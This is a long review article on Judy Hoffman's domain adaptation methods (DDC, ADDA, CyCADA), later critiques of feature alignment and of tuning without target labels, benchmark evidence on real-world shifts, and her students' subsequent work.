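# Judy Hoffman's influence on research into distribution shift: methods, students and critiques

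## Domain adaptation and the three methods: DDC, ADDA and CyCADA

Judy Hoffman is a computer vision researcher who studies how recognition systems fail when their input changes, and how to repair them. Between 2014 and 2017 she co-developed three methods for adapting a neural network to images unlike its training data: Deep Domain Confusion (DDC), Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation (ADDA) and Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Domain Adaptation (CyCADA). Eric Tzeng of the University of California, Berkeley is first author of the DDC and ADDA papers, and Kate Saenko and Trevor Darrell are co-authors of all three. Other groups published similar methods at about the same time.

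Hoffman received her PhD from Berkeley in 2016 under Darrell. Her *Complete C.V.* (2024) lists postdoctoral posts at Stanford (2016–17) and Berkeley (2017–18), a year as a visiting scientist at Facebook AI Research, and a faculty post at Georgia Tech from August 2019. She announced a move to UC Irvine in January 2026 on her web page, and UC Irvine's *Our people* page now lists her as one of two co-directors of its machine learning centre.

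### Distribution shift and unsupervised domain adaptation

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. In *CyCADA*, Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017) give the example of a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a label such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel of a dashcam picture. After training on real street photographs, their network correctly labels 93% of the pixels in new ones. The same kind of network trained on computer-rendered streets correctly labels 54% of the pixels in real photographs and fails to pick out the road. Rendered images are still appealing because they come in large numbers and already labeled, while people have to label photographs by hand.

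In this example the rendered streets are the source domain, meaning the labelled data, and the photographs are the target domain, the different data on which the model must work. Unsupervised domain adaptation is the task of fitting a model to the target domain with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, state it formally. The learner receives pairs $(x, y)$ from a source distribution and bare inputs $x$ from a target distribution, and must find a classifier $\eta$ with a low target risk,

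$$R_T(\eta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim T}\big(\eta(x) \neq y\big),$$

without ever having a target label. Results in this field usually sit between two reference points. The lower one is the source-only model, which learns from source labels and goes to the target without adaptation. The upper one is an oracle, which uses target labels; in all the results below, the oracle is a network trained on them.

Domain adaptation can be confused with two related problems because of their names. In domain generalization, the model trains without any target images, even unlabelled ones, so the driving model would have to work in a city it had no pictures of. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. In an interview with CVPR Daily, Hoffman listed it and domain adaptation as separate tasks within her work. Several adaptation methods are also called "adversarial", but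 the adversary in those methods is a second network used during training, rather than someone tampering with the images.

All three of Hoffman's methods rely on alignment: they make source and target data look alike to the model. A theorem by Shai Ben-David and co-workers, which Ganin and colleagues restate, gives the reason for expecting this to help. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, it reads

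$$R_T(\eta) \;\le\; R_S(\eta) + \hat d_{\mathcal H}(S,T) + \beta .$$

Here $R_S$ is the error on the source, and $\hat d_{\mathcal H}$ measures how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier has an error rate $\epsilon$, a usable estimate of the distance is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 2 when the domains separate perfectly and 0 when the classifier does no better than chance. Training on source labels lowers the first term and alignment lowers the second. The last term, $\beta$, is at least the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. Computing it requires target labels, and alignment does nothing to keep it small.

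### DDC: matching the averages

Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, measured the distance between domains in about the simplest way possible. They took the average feature vector of the source images and the average feature vector of the target images, and computed how far apart the two lie. This is a basic form of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \lVert \bar\phi_S - \bar\phi_T \rVert,$$

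where $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of image $x$, and $\bar\phi_S$ and $\bar\phi_T$ are its averages over the source images and the target images. They then trained the network on a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \text{MMD}^2 .$$

The first term is classification error on the available labelled images, which are all source images in the unsupervised case. The second term doesn't require labels, so it uses images from both domains. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Tzeng and colleagues used 0.25.

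DDC starts with an existing network of five convolutional and three fully connected layers, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It adds one narrow adaptation layer and applies the MMD penalty there. Tzeng and colleagues also used the MMD to choose the layer's position and width. They computed the MMD at each fully connected layer of the pretrained network and found it lowest at the second, known as fc7, so they placed the new layer after it. They then trained networks with adaptation layers of 64 to 4,096 units, doubling the width each time, and kept the width with the lowest MMD, which was 256.

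Researchers now call a rule like this, which picks settings without target labels, a validator. The evidence for this one was slim. Tzeng and colleagues compared it with true target accuracy for a handful of layers and seven widths, on a single pair of domains. It ranked the layers correctly, but the width it picked, 256, was not the most accurate, and they described the curve as irregular. They also could not have used MMD to choose $\lambda$. They noted that a very large $\lambda$ makes the network squeeze all images into nearly the same point. The distance between the averages is then close to zero, but the features are useless.

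They tested DDC on Office, a benchmark of 31 kinds of office object, with images from Amazon product listings, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Without target labels, DDC reached 59.4% on the hardest of three transfers, Amazon to webcam, against 52.2% for DeCAF, an earlier set of pretrained features that Hoffman also helped to develop. Training curves for this transfer showed that without the penalty, the network learned faster at first but then overfitted to the Amazon pictures and lost accuracy on the webcam ones.

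### From averages to a discriminator

DDC matches the average features of source and target images. Despite the word "confusion" in its name, it has no domain classifier to confuse. Domains with matching averages can still be easy to tell apart. For example, if a feature equals 0 for every source image, −1 for half the target images and +1 for the other half, the averages are equal, but a simple classifier can separate the domains without error.

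Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky of Skoltech in Moscow had already proposed something stricter. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, first posted their method in September 2014, about three months before DDC appeared; a later version describes DDC as concurrent work and as a "first-order" approximation to their own. They attached a discriminator to the features, that is, a network trained to tell which domain an example comes from. The discriminator learns to lower its loss $L_d$ while the feature extractor learns to raise it. Between the two sits a "gradient reversal layer", which passes features through unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The feature parameters $\theta_f$ therefore follow the update

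$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $L_y$ is the ordinary label loss on source images and $\mu$ the step size. The minus sign before $\lambda$ is the whole trick. With a plus sign the features would drift apart, since that would make the discriminator's job easier. Ganin and Lempitsky related the method to Ben-David's bound. In a longer paper, posted in 2015 and published in a journal in 2016, Ganin and colleagues developed the theory further and used the name DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network.

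The Berkeley group took the same step a year after DDC. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, a paper on which Tzeng and Hoffman are equal first authors, trained a domain classifier and then changed the features until its output was as close as possible to fifty-fifty. If $q_d$ is the probability that the classifier gives to domain $d$, and $D$ is the number of domains, the domain confusion loss is

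$$\mathcal L_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_d \frac{1}{D}\log q_d .$$

Training alternates between improving the classifier and lowering this loss. To check the outcome, Tzeng and colleagues trained a new classifier to separate Amazon from webcam images. It was 99% accurate on ordinary pretrained features and 56% accurate on features trained with this loss. The distance estimate given above therefore falls from about 1.96 to about 0.24.

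Recognition improved far less than these figures might suggest. On the transfer from Amazon to webcam images, domain confusion alone raised accuracy from 54.2% to 55.2% for object types with no labelled target images, and from 82.5% to 82.8% when every type had a few. A likely reason, which Tzeng and colleagues acknowledged, is that pulling the two domains together does not guarantee that their classes line up. They added a second loss to carry over the similarities between classes, so that a bottle stays closer to a mug than to a keyboard. With both losses, average accuracy over six transfers rose from 62.0% to 66.4% for the types without target labels. But the second loss needs some labelled target images, which unsupervised adaptation does not have.

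### ADDA: three design choices and training in stages

By 2017 there were several adversarial methods, and *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes them in one framework, where they differ in three choices. The base model can be discriminative (it maps images to features for classification) or generative (it also learns to produce images). Source and target images can pass through one network with shared weights or through two separate ones. The loss that trains the features against the discriminator can also take several forms. The paper's own method, ADDA, combines these choices in a way that nobody had tried. The table compares it with gradient reversal, the 2015 domain confusion method and CoGAN, an image-generating method by Ming-Yu Liu and Oncel Tuzel. The last column gives accuracy when the source is SVHN (house numbers from street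 photographs) and the target is MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Method | Base model | Weights | Loss for the features | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | discriminative | one network | none | 60.1% |
| Gradient reversal | discriminative | shared | minimax | 73.9% |
| Domain confusion | discriminative | shared | confusion | 68.1% |
| CoGAN | generative | separate | GAN | did not converge |
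| ADDA | discriminative | separate | GAN | 76.0% |

Training runs in stages. First, a source encoder $M_s$ and a classifier $C$ learn from the labelled source images in the usual way:

$$\min_{M_s, C}\; -\mathbb E\big[\log C_{y_s}(M_s(x_s))\big],$$

where $C_{y_s}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y_s$ of the source image $x_s$. The source encoder is then frozen. A second encoder $M_t$, for target images, starts as an exact copy of it. From here on two steps alternate. The discriminator $D$, whose output is the probability that a feature vector came from the source, learns to separate the domains:

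$$\min_D\; -\mathbb E_{x_s}[\log D(M_s(x_s))] - \mathbb E_{x_t}[\log(1 - D(M_t(x_t)))],$$

and the target encoder learns to produce features that the discriminator takes for source features:

$$\min_{M_t}\; -\mathbb E_{x_t}[\log D(M_t(x_t))].$$

At test time a target image goes through $M_t$ and then through the old classifier $C$.

The last formula is the "GAN loss", which comes from generative adversarial networks, where an image generator trains against a discriminator. Gradient reversal would instead have the encoder minimise $\log(1 - D(M_t(x_t)))$. Both losses have the same goal, but they behave differently early in training, when the discriminator easily tells source from target. If $D$ gives a target image a 0.01 probability of being a source image, the gradient that reaches the encoder through the discriminator's final score has size 0.01 under gradient reversal and 0.99 under the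 GAN loss. Training with the GAN loss can oscillate if both sets of features change at once, but freezing the source encoder removes that problem.

Separate encoders let the target network process its images differently, but this freedom also lets it mismatch the classes. The last two formulas contain no labels, so the adversarial loss would be just as low if $M_t$ sent every 3 to the region where the classifier expects a 7 and every 7 to the region for 3. The right matching is more likely only because $M_t$ starts as a copy of a network that already sorts digits fairly well. Tzeng and colleagues warned that training could reach degenerate solutions without careful initialisation.

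The harder test in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* moved from colour photographs to depth images, in which each pixel records distance. It used crops of 19 kinds of household object from indoor scenes, with 2,186 labelled colour crops as the source and 2,401 unlabelled depth crops as the target. ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a model trained on depth labels reached 46.8%, so ADDA recovered a little over a fifth of the accuracy lost to the shift. Results varied widely by class. Accuracy rose from 2.9% to 44.7% for counters but stayed at zero for bathtubs, dressers and toilets. It fell from 58.7% to 29.7% for pillows, and also fell for night stands, desks and doors.

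The loss on pillows is less bad than it looks. The source-only network had labelled most of the depth images "pillow", so it got many pillows right by accident, and a network with a more sensible spread of labels was bound to lose some of them. The other three declines amount to six images. The paper presents its headline accuracies, 13.9% before adaptation and 21.1% after it, as averages over categories, but they are calculated over all images, a quarter of which show chairs. If every class counts equally, the same results give 6.1% before adaptation, 12.3% after it and 38.3% for the oracle. The proportion of the gap to the oracle that adaptation recovers hardly changes, at just under a fifth.

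### CyCADA: changing the images themselves

Hoffman is first author of CyCADA, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Hoffman and colleagues started from two criticisms of feature alignment. First, it can match the wrong classes, such as cars in the target data with bicycles in the source data. Second, features near the end of a network can miss low-level differences in colour and texture, which matter a good deal when labelling every pixel.

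So they moved alignment into the images. A network $G_{S\to T}$ redraws each source image in the style of the target, and a discriminator $D_T$ learns to tell redrawn images from real target ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb E_{x_t}[\log D_T(x_t)] + \mathbb E_{x_s}[\log(1 - D_T(G_{S\to T}(x_s)))].$$

A redrawn image keeps its source label, so a new model can learn from correctly labeled images that look like the target, provided that the redrawing has not changed what the picture shows. This loss does not prevent such changes, so most of CyCADA's other parts are designed to prevent them.

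The first safeguard is the cycle loss, which Hoffman and colleagues took from CycleGAN, an image translation method by Jun-Yan Zhu, Taesung Park, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros, who are also co-authors of CyCADA. A second network, $G_{T\to S}$, translates in the other direction, and an image that makes the round trip should come back as it was:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb E_{x_s}\lVert G_{T\to S}(G_{S\to T}(x_s)) - x_s\rVert_1 + \mathbb E_{x_t}\lVert G_{S\to T}(G_{T\to S}(x_t)) - x_t\rVert_1 .$$

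The semantic loss penalizes translations that change the label a frozen source classifier $f_S$ gives an image. An adversarial loss on features, similar to ADDA's, then reduces the differences that remain after translation. The full objective is the sum of the task loss on the translated images, a GAN loss for each direction of translation, and the feature, cycle and semantic losses.

CyCADA's cycle loss alone does not ensure that a translated image keeps its label. When Hoffman and colleagues left out the semantic loss on SVHN to MNIST, they saw label flipping, in which a house number became a convincing handwritten digit of the wrong value and then turned back into the correct house number. A translator that swaps two digits in one direction and swaps them back in the other satisfies both the discriminator and the cycle loss. Label flipping also occurred when they kept the semantic loss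 but left out the cycle loss, because the semantic labels come from a source-only classifier that gets about a third of MNIST digits wrong.

The full CyCADA method raised accuracy on SVHN to MNIST from 67.1% to 90.4%, against 99.2% for an oracle trained on MNIST labels. Image translation alone reached 70.3%, below ADDA's 76.0%, so the large gain on this shift depended on combining translation with feature alignment. On the easier transfers between MNIST and USPS, another set of handwritten digits, adding feature alignment to translation improved accuracy by at most a tenth of a point. The CyCADA paper's source-only accuracy of 67.1% is seven points higher than the ADDA paper's for the same pair of datasets. That difference is nearly half the size of ADDA's gain, which makes comparisons between the two papers risky.

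The result closest to practical use comes from the driving example. The source was 24,966 labelled frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (the GTA5 dataset). The target was Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs, with 19,998 unlabelled images for training and 500 for testing. Hoffman and colleagues scored the output with several measures, including pixel accuracy, which is the share of all pixels labelled correctly. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated for each class as the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that either have the label or received it. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average over the 19 classes. The table shows results for the segmentation network built on VGG16, a standard pretrained network. Its last column is the gain from CyCADA as a share of the gap between the source-only model and an oracle trained on Cityscapes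 labels.

| Score | Source-only | CyCADA | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 54.0 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 76% |
| mIoU | 17.9 | 35.4 | 60.3 | 41% |
| IoU, road | 26.0 | 85.2 | 96.4 | 84% |
| IoU, car | 40.0 | 76.9 | 89.4 | 75% |
| IoU, traffic sign | 2.5 | 21.5 | 60.1 | 33% |
| IoU, train | 0.0 | 4.5 | 38.6 | 12% |
| IoU, bicycle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 0% |

CyCADA closed three quarters of the gap in pixel accuracy but only about two fifths of the gap in mIoU. Road fills a large part of most street images, so labelling it correctly raises pixel accuracy a lot. In mIoU, road is one of nineteen classes, and its gain of 59 points adds only about 3 to the average. Bicycles cover few pixels but count as much as road in mIoU, and they did not improve at all. A third score in the paper weights the same IoU values by how common each class is. CyCADA closed 70% of the gap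 on that score, which confirms that the weighting explains most of the disagreement. Hoffman and colleagues wrote of "nearly closing the gap" in their introduction, which fits only pixel accuracy, but their results section also gives the figure of about 40%. They attributed the failure on trains and bicycles to how rarely these appear in the game. For a car that has to avoid cyclists, mIoU is probably the less misleading score, though neither score measures safety.

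This experiment left out the semantic loss, so it did not test the complete method. Using that loss would have required holding the translators, the discriminators and an extra segmentation network in memory at once, and Hoffman and colleagues did not have enough memory. They trained the remaining parts in stages, without the loss that had stopped label flipping on digits. They could still inspect the translated street images. The colours had become duller and the road surface smoother, as in Cityscapes, and the network also tended to add a hood ornament at the bottom of the frame.

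## Objections to alignment and to the way its gains were measured

DDC, ADDA and CyCADA all raised accuracy in the papers that introduced them. An engineer with labelled source images and unlabelled target images can expect the same on a new problem only if three premises hold:

1. Aligned domains keep their classes matched, so that target cars end up near source cars and not near source bicycles.
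2. The engineer can tune the method, and decide when to stop training, without target labels.
3. The shifts in benchmark datasets resemble the shifts that models meet in use.

Later work has tested all three, and each of them fails under fairly common conditions.

### Do aligned domains keep their classes matched?

The usual case for alignment rests on the bound of Ben-David and co-workers. Its last term depends on the lowest total error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed that alignment can make this error large.

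In their example, every input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda^*$ is 0. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can do better than chance. But the upper half of the interval is class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so $\lambda^*$ is now 1, and a perfect source classifier gets every target input wrong.

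In this example, the two classes are equally common in both domains, and the failure comes only from swapping them. Label shift, a change in how common each class is, causes a separate failure. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on moving models from simulation to the real world, lists swapped classes and label shift as distinct limits of alignment.

As an example of label shift, suppose half the source images show cats and half show dogs, while 90% of the target images show cats. Suppose also that alignment is perfect and the classifier makes no errors on the source, so it labels half of the source images as dogs. Because the target features have exactly the same distribution, it also labels half of the target images as dogs. Only 10% of the target images show dogs, so at least 40% of them are cats mislabeled as dogs. Labeling every target image as a cat would give an error rate of only 10%.

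The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues proved covers imperfect alignment too. If $h$ stands for the classifier, $Y$ for the labels and $Z$ for the features, then

$$R_S(h) + R_T(h) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The reasoning is that a classifier cannot make its predictions differ more between domains than its features do. If the true class proportions differ and the features don't, the predictions must be wrong somewhere. The bound is loose: for the cats and dogs it guarantees a total error of only about 7%, where simple counting gives 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it is not the tightest possible. They also extended it to separate source and target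 encoders, and named ADDA's paper as one that uses them.

The bound limits the sum of the two errors, so a model could still do well on the target by doing badly on the source, for example by calling 90% of all images cats. But alignment methods train the source error towards zero, and the right proportions are unknown without target labels. Partial alignment is a more realistic way to avoid the bound, since real discriminators never force the two distributions to be identical. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets and saw target accuracy climb within about ten iterations and then slowly fall, while source accuracy kept rising. That fits the theory, but the digit datasets differ in more than class proportions, and some of the decline could come from swapped classes.

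CyCADA's semantic loss directly penalizes swapped classes, but it can't remove the conflict that label shift creates. If translated source images matched the target images exactly, 90% of them would have to show cats, although only half are labeled as cats. The discriminator would reward turning dogs into cats and the semantic loss would penalize it, so training could only balance the two. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states more generally that the lower bound does not depend on the algorithm. It proposes matching the domains class by class instead of as a whole.

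Label shift, a change in class proportions between domains, is easier to correct. *RLSbench* (2023) found that popular adaptation methods often beat a model trained only on source data when class proportions stayed the same, but fell below it when the proportions changed severely. It then added two corrections. The first resampled the training data so that classes were about equally common in both domains, using the model's own predictions in place of target labels. The second adjusted the final classifier with an estimate of the target proportions. With both corrections, existing methods again significantly outperformed the source-only model.

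### Can a method be tuned without target labels?

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the weight on the alignment loss, the learning rate and the number of training steps. In supervised learning, researchers choose them by checking accuracy on labelled examples held back from training, but unsupervised adaptation has no labelled examples from the target domain.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, surveyed 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, of which 35 had official code. In 30 of those 35 repositories, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and three more used target labels in some other way. Only 11 of the 35 papers mentioned how they chose models, and the description matched the code in only two. So most published gains showed how well a method could perform when target labels were available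 for choosing the model, although the methods were meant to work without those labels.

Musgrave and colleagues then reran methods from 20 papers on 19 transfer tasks, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each method on each task. They also used target labels to choose the settings for the results below, so these are best-case figures. OfficeHome is a larger benchmark of everyday objects in photographs, product pictures, clip art and paintings, and MNIST-M is MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. MMD here means a method by Mingsheng Long and co-workers that is later and more elaborate than DDC. MCC penalises target predictions that are split between classes and does not align domains.

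| Method | Office31, mean of 6 tasks | OfficeHome, mean of 12 tasks | MNIST to MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.3 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| ADDA | 76.2 | 59.7 | 84.9 |
| Domain confusion (2015) | 84.6 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| MMD | 85.1 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 65.7 | 93.8 |
| MCC | 87.9 | 69.8 | 63.1 |

ADDA did worse than no adaptation on 17 of the 18 office and household tasks, even with settings chosen using target labels, yet it gained 27 points on MNIST-M. These results count against ADDA but not against adversarial adaptation in general, because the older DANN and the Berkeley group's own 2015 domain confusion loss both beat the source-only model on all three benchmarks.

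In their re-test, Musgrave and colleagues used one optimizer, one learning-rate schedule and one batch size throughout, and the same learning rate for every network within a method. They acknowledged that some methods may need other settings to perform their best. ADDA may well be one of them, since Tzeng and colleagues had warned that it needed careful initialisation. The re-test did not include DDC or CyCADA.

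Choosing settings without target labels lowered accuracy far more than choosing the wrong method did. One validator, deep embedded validation (DEV), computes the error on source images but gives more weight to those that resemble the target. On the transfer from Amazon to webcam images, DEV picked a model with 79.1% accuracy when the best available had 94.0%, even after Musgrave and colleagues had discarded models with poor source accuracy. Another validator, soft neighbourhood density, favours target features that have many close neighbours, so a network that maps all images to one point scores very well. On all six Office31 tasks this validator picked a model with 3.2% accuracy, the same as guessing among 31 classes. Tzeng and colleagues considered using the MMD to choose DDC's settings, but it had the same weakness.

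Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) found better validators in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, which compared 15 of them on 21 shifts, using separate target images for training, validation and testing. V-measure, a score of cluster quality, had the best average rank. MCC reached 72.4% when its settings were chosen using target labels, against 63.5% for the source-only model, and choosing the settings with V-measure kept about 70% of that gain. Adversarial adaptation was harder to tune. DANN reached 68.3% with settings chosen using target labels but at most 64.8% with any of the 15 validators, losing most of its advantage over the source-only model. Only a quarter of the DANN models saved during training beat the source-only model, against 43% for MCC. The comparison did not include ADDA.

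Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, extended the question to text, tables and brain signals, with 51 shifts in all. Their best validator, circular validation, adapts a model from source to target, labels the target with it, adapts back and checks how many of the original source labels are recovered. Its score correlated at 0.71 with true target accuracy, while DEV's correlation was close to zero. Because circular validation requires training twice, they left it out for deep networks. With the remaining validators, DANN scored 79% on Office31 and MCC 83%, compared with 77% for the source-only network and 96% for a network trained on target labels. On brain signals, DANN scored 41%, compared with 54% without adaptation. Even these figures are slightly too high, because they chose each method's validator using average target accuracy.

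Choosing a model without target labels still lowers accuracy in medical imaging, where the shifts are between real patient datasets. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained a pool of adaptation methods on seven transfers between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 90.8% when models were chosen with target labels and 81.5% with the best single validator. Their own approach takes each validator's top choice from each method, averages the predictions of these models, and picks the model that agrees with this average most often. It reached 84.5%, which recovers about a third of the loss. They did not report a source-only result, so the experiment shows how hard it is to choose a model but not whether adaptation was worth doing.

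### Do benchmark shifts resemble real ones?

Most of the benchmarks above change the style of the images, such as from photographs to clip art, but keep the same kinds of object. The differences between hospitals, countries or camera sites are less clear-cut. The table gives results from three studies of such shifts. The oracle is a network trained on target labels, and the fourth column shows the best result from any tested method that used unlabelled target images.

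| Shift | Source-only | DANN | Best with unlabelled target images | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 91.4 (SwAV) | not reported |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region (FMoW) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| Places, USA to Asia (GeoPlaces) | 36.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 (MemSAC) | 49.6 |
| Objects, USA to Asia (GeoImNet) | 37.0 | 32.9 | 36.7 (MemSAC) | 60.4 |
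| Household items, richer to poorer regions (Dollar Street) | 54.7 | 54.8 | 58.7 (self-training) | 67.7 |
| Tagged web photos, North America to other continents (GeoYFCC) | 42.9 | 42.6 | 45.2 (self-training) | 56.8 |

The first two rows come from *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Kate Saenko, also a co-author of DDC, ADDA and CyCADA. The group added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets of real-world shifts. They chose settings using labelled data from separate validation domains, such as another hospital, so target labels did not influence the choice. Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the source data. On tumour slides, DANN was almost 14 points less accurate than ordinary training, although its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs.

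To check whether they had implemented the methods badly, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, using a shift from photographs to sketches. Every method except CORAL beat ordinary training there. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the shifts and not the code, which is direct evidence that success on the usual benchmarks does not carry over to other shifts.

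On the tumour slides, unlabelled images can also help without alignment. SwAV, which pretrains a network by grouping unlabelled images and then fine-tunes it on source labels, raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.4%. Noisy Student, in which a trained model labels the new images for its successor, reached 86.7%. Random changes to the colour and shape of the training images had already raised the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any target data. The colour changes imitate differences in how hospitals stain their slides, so knowing the cause of the shift helped more here than a general method for removing it.

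For *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) collected photographs of places and objects from the United States and Asia. All eight adaptation methods they tested had lower top-1 accuracy than the source-only model, in both directions and on both collections. Label shift is part of the reason, since baseball stadiums are common in one set and monasteries in the other. When Kalluri and colleagues balanced the classes, the drop in accuracy from American to Asian images shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for places and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. The remaining drop comes largely from differences in the design of things such as candles and castles, and in their surroundings, and aligning features doesn't teach a network that an unfamiliar object is a candle. The study may understate how well the methods can perform, though, because Kalluri and colleagues used the settings recommended in the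 original papers without retuning them.

Hoffman's own group reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022) adapted models trained on pictures from North America and Europe to household photographs from Africa, Asia and South America. They built a second test from tagged web photographs. MMD gained 1.1 points on the household photographs and 0.7 on the web photographs, while DANN made almost no difference to either. SENTRY, a method from the same group, did no better. Simple self-training, in which the model learns from its own predictions when it is at least 90% confident, gained 4.1 and 2.3 points, or about 31% and 17% of the gap to a model trained on target labels. Self-training also used a modified network and class balancing, but SENTRY used both too, so they are unlikely to explain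 the difference between the two methods.

Prabhu and colleagues traced part of the remaining gap to what they call subpopulation shift, where the mix of items inside a class changes. Brooms make up a larger share of "cleaning equipment" in the target photographs than in the source ones. Classes with more of this shift tended to lose more accuracy relative to the oracle, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.39. Surroundings also mattered. Toothbrushes, for example, were mostly in bathrooms in the source photographs but in many other places in the target ones. The researchers compared whole continents and cautioned that income differences within a region can be larger than those between regions.

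*Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a method that adapts a trained model without reusing the source data. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at different sites, the method improved average accuracy by 12.4% over the best competing method when models were chosen without target labels. Because the comparison is with other adaptation methods, it doesn't show how much any of them improves on the unadapted model.

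### When adaptation does help

Defenders of alignment can fairly reply that the theory rules out less than it seems to. The lower bound matters only when class proportions differ, and *RLSbench* showed that fairly simple corrections handle much of that problem. Where the proportions are similar and mainly the style changes, the gains can be large and repeatable. An independent group that was sceptical of the field's results reported DANN's 36-point gain on MNIST-M, and CyCADA's gains on street scenes came under the same favourable kind of shift. Lalou and colleagues suggest that this is because networks can often separate what an image shows from its style, so some features work in both domains.

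This reply depends on knowing what kind of shift one has, and unlabelled target images don't fully reveal it. *PAS* (2026) points out that they also don't fully show whether the assumptions behind adaptation hold, including similar class proportions. It proposes a score that predicts target accuracy before adaptation, to help choose a source dataset and a pretrained model. For tables, text and signals where the type of shift is unknown, Lalou and colleagues recommend simple linear corrections, which gave modest gains and seldom did harm.

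The other option is to label some target images. Musgrave and colleagues argued that anyone who has such labels should train on them, and that the money spent on an unreliable validator might be better spent on labelling. Even a small labelled sample can reveal a serious failure. With 200 images and an accuracy of about 65%, the standard error is roughly 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a loss like DANN's on the tumour slides but too large to confirm a gain of one or two points. Gains of that size were about the most that alignment achieved on the geographic shifts.

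## Students, collaborators and the work that followed

The best evidence of Hoffman's influence is the later work of her students and collaborators, and the outside groups that credit her papers with a task or a method. Citation counts are a poor guide in this field. Researchers may cite ADDA because they build on it, need a baseline to beat, or want to name an approach they are leaving behind. Hoffman's own group cited it for the last reason in 2025.

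### Hoffman's aims and the students she trained

Hoffman came to domain adaptation through Kate Saenko. In CVPR Daily's *Women in Computer Vision* (2021), she recalled hearing Saenko, then a postdoc, give a talk on it early in Hoffman's PhD, and choosing the problem because it seemed important and open. By then, her interests had widened to robustness in general and to failures that affect some populations more than others. When she won a National Science Foundation award in 2022, she called current systems "brittle" in Georgia Tech's *Faculty Member Earns NSF CAREER Award for Computer Vision and AI Research*. A driving model will have to handle snow, fog and unfamiliar street signs, and the rarest conditions will be missing from its training data. In her research statement, Hoffman also aims to reduce computation time and build benchmarks and tools for understanding model errors.

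Her first three PhD graduates, who all started in 2019, worked on different parts of this programme. The Hoffman AI Lab's *Members* page lists their first jobs. Viraj Prabhu, who went to Salesforce AI Research in 2023, worked most directly on adaptation and is first author of SENTRY, LANCE and the group's geographic study. Prithvijit Chattopadhyay wrote a thesis on training robust vision models with synthetic data and is now a research scientist at NVIDIA. Daniel Bolya, who went to Meta in 2024, worked mainly on efficiency. *Token Merging* (2023) speeds up vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, by combining similar patches. His work shows Hoffman's influence as an adviser, but it isn't evidence that her adaptation methods spread.

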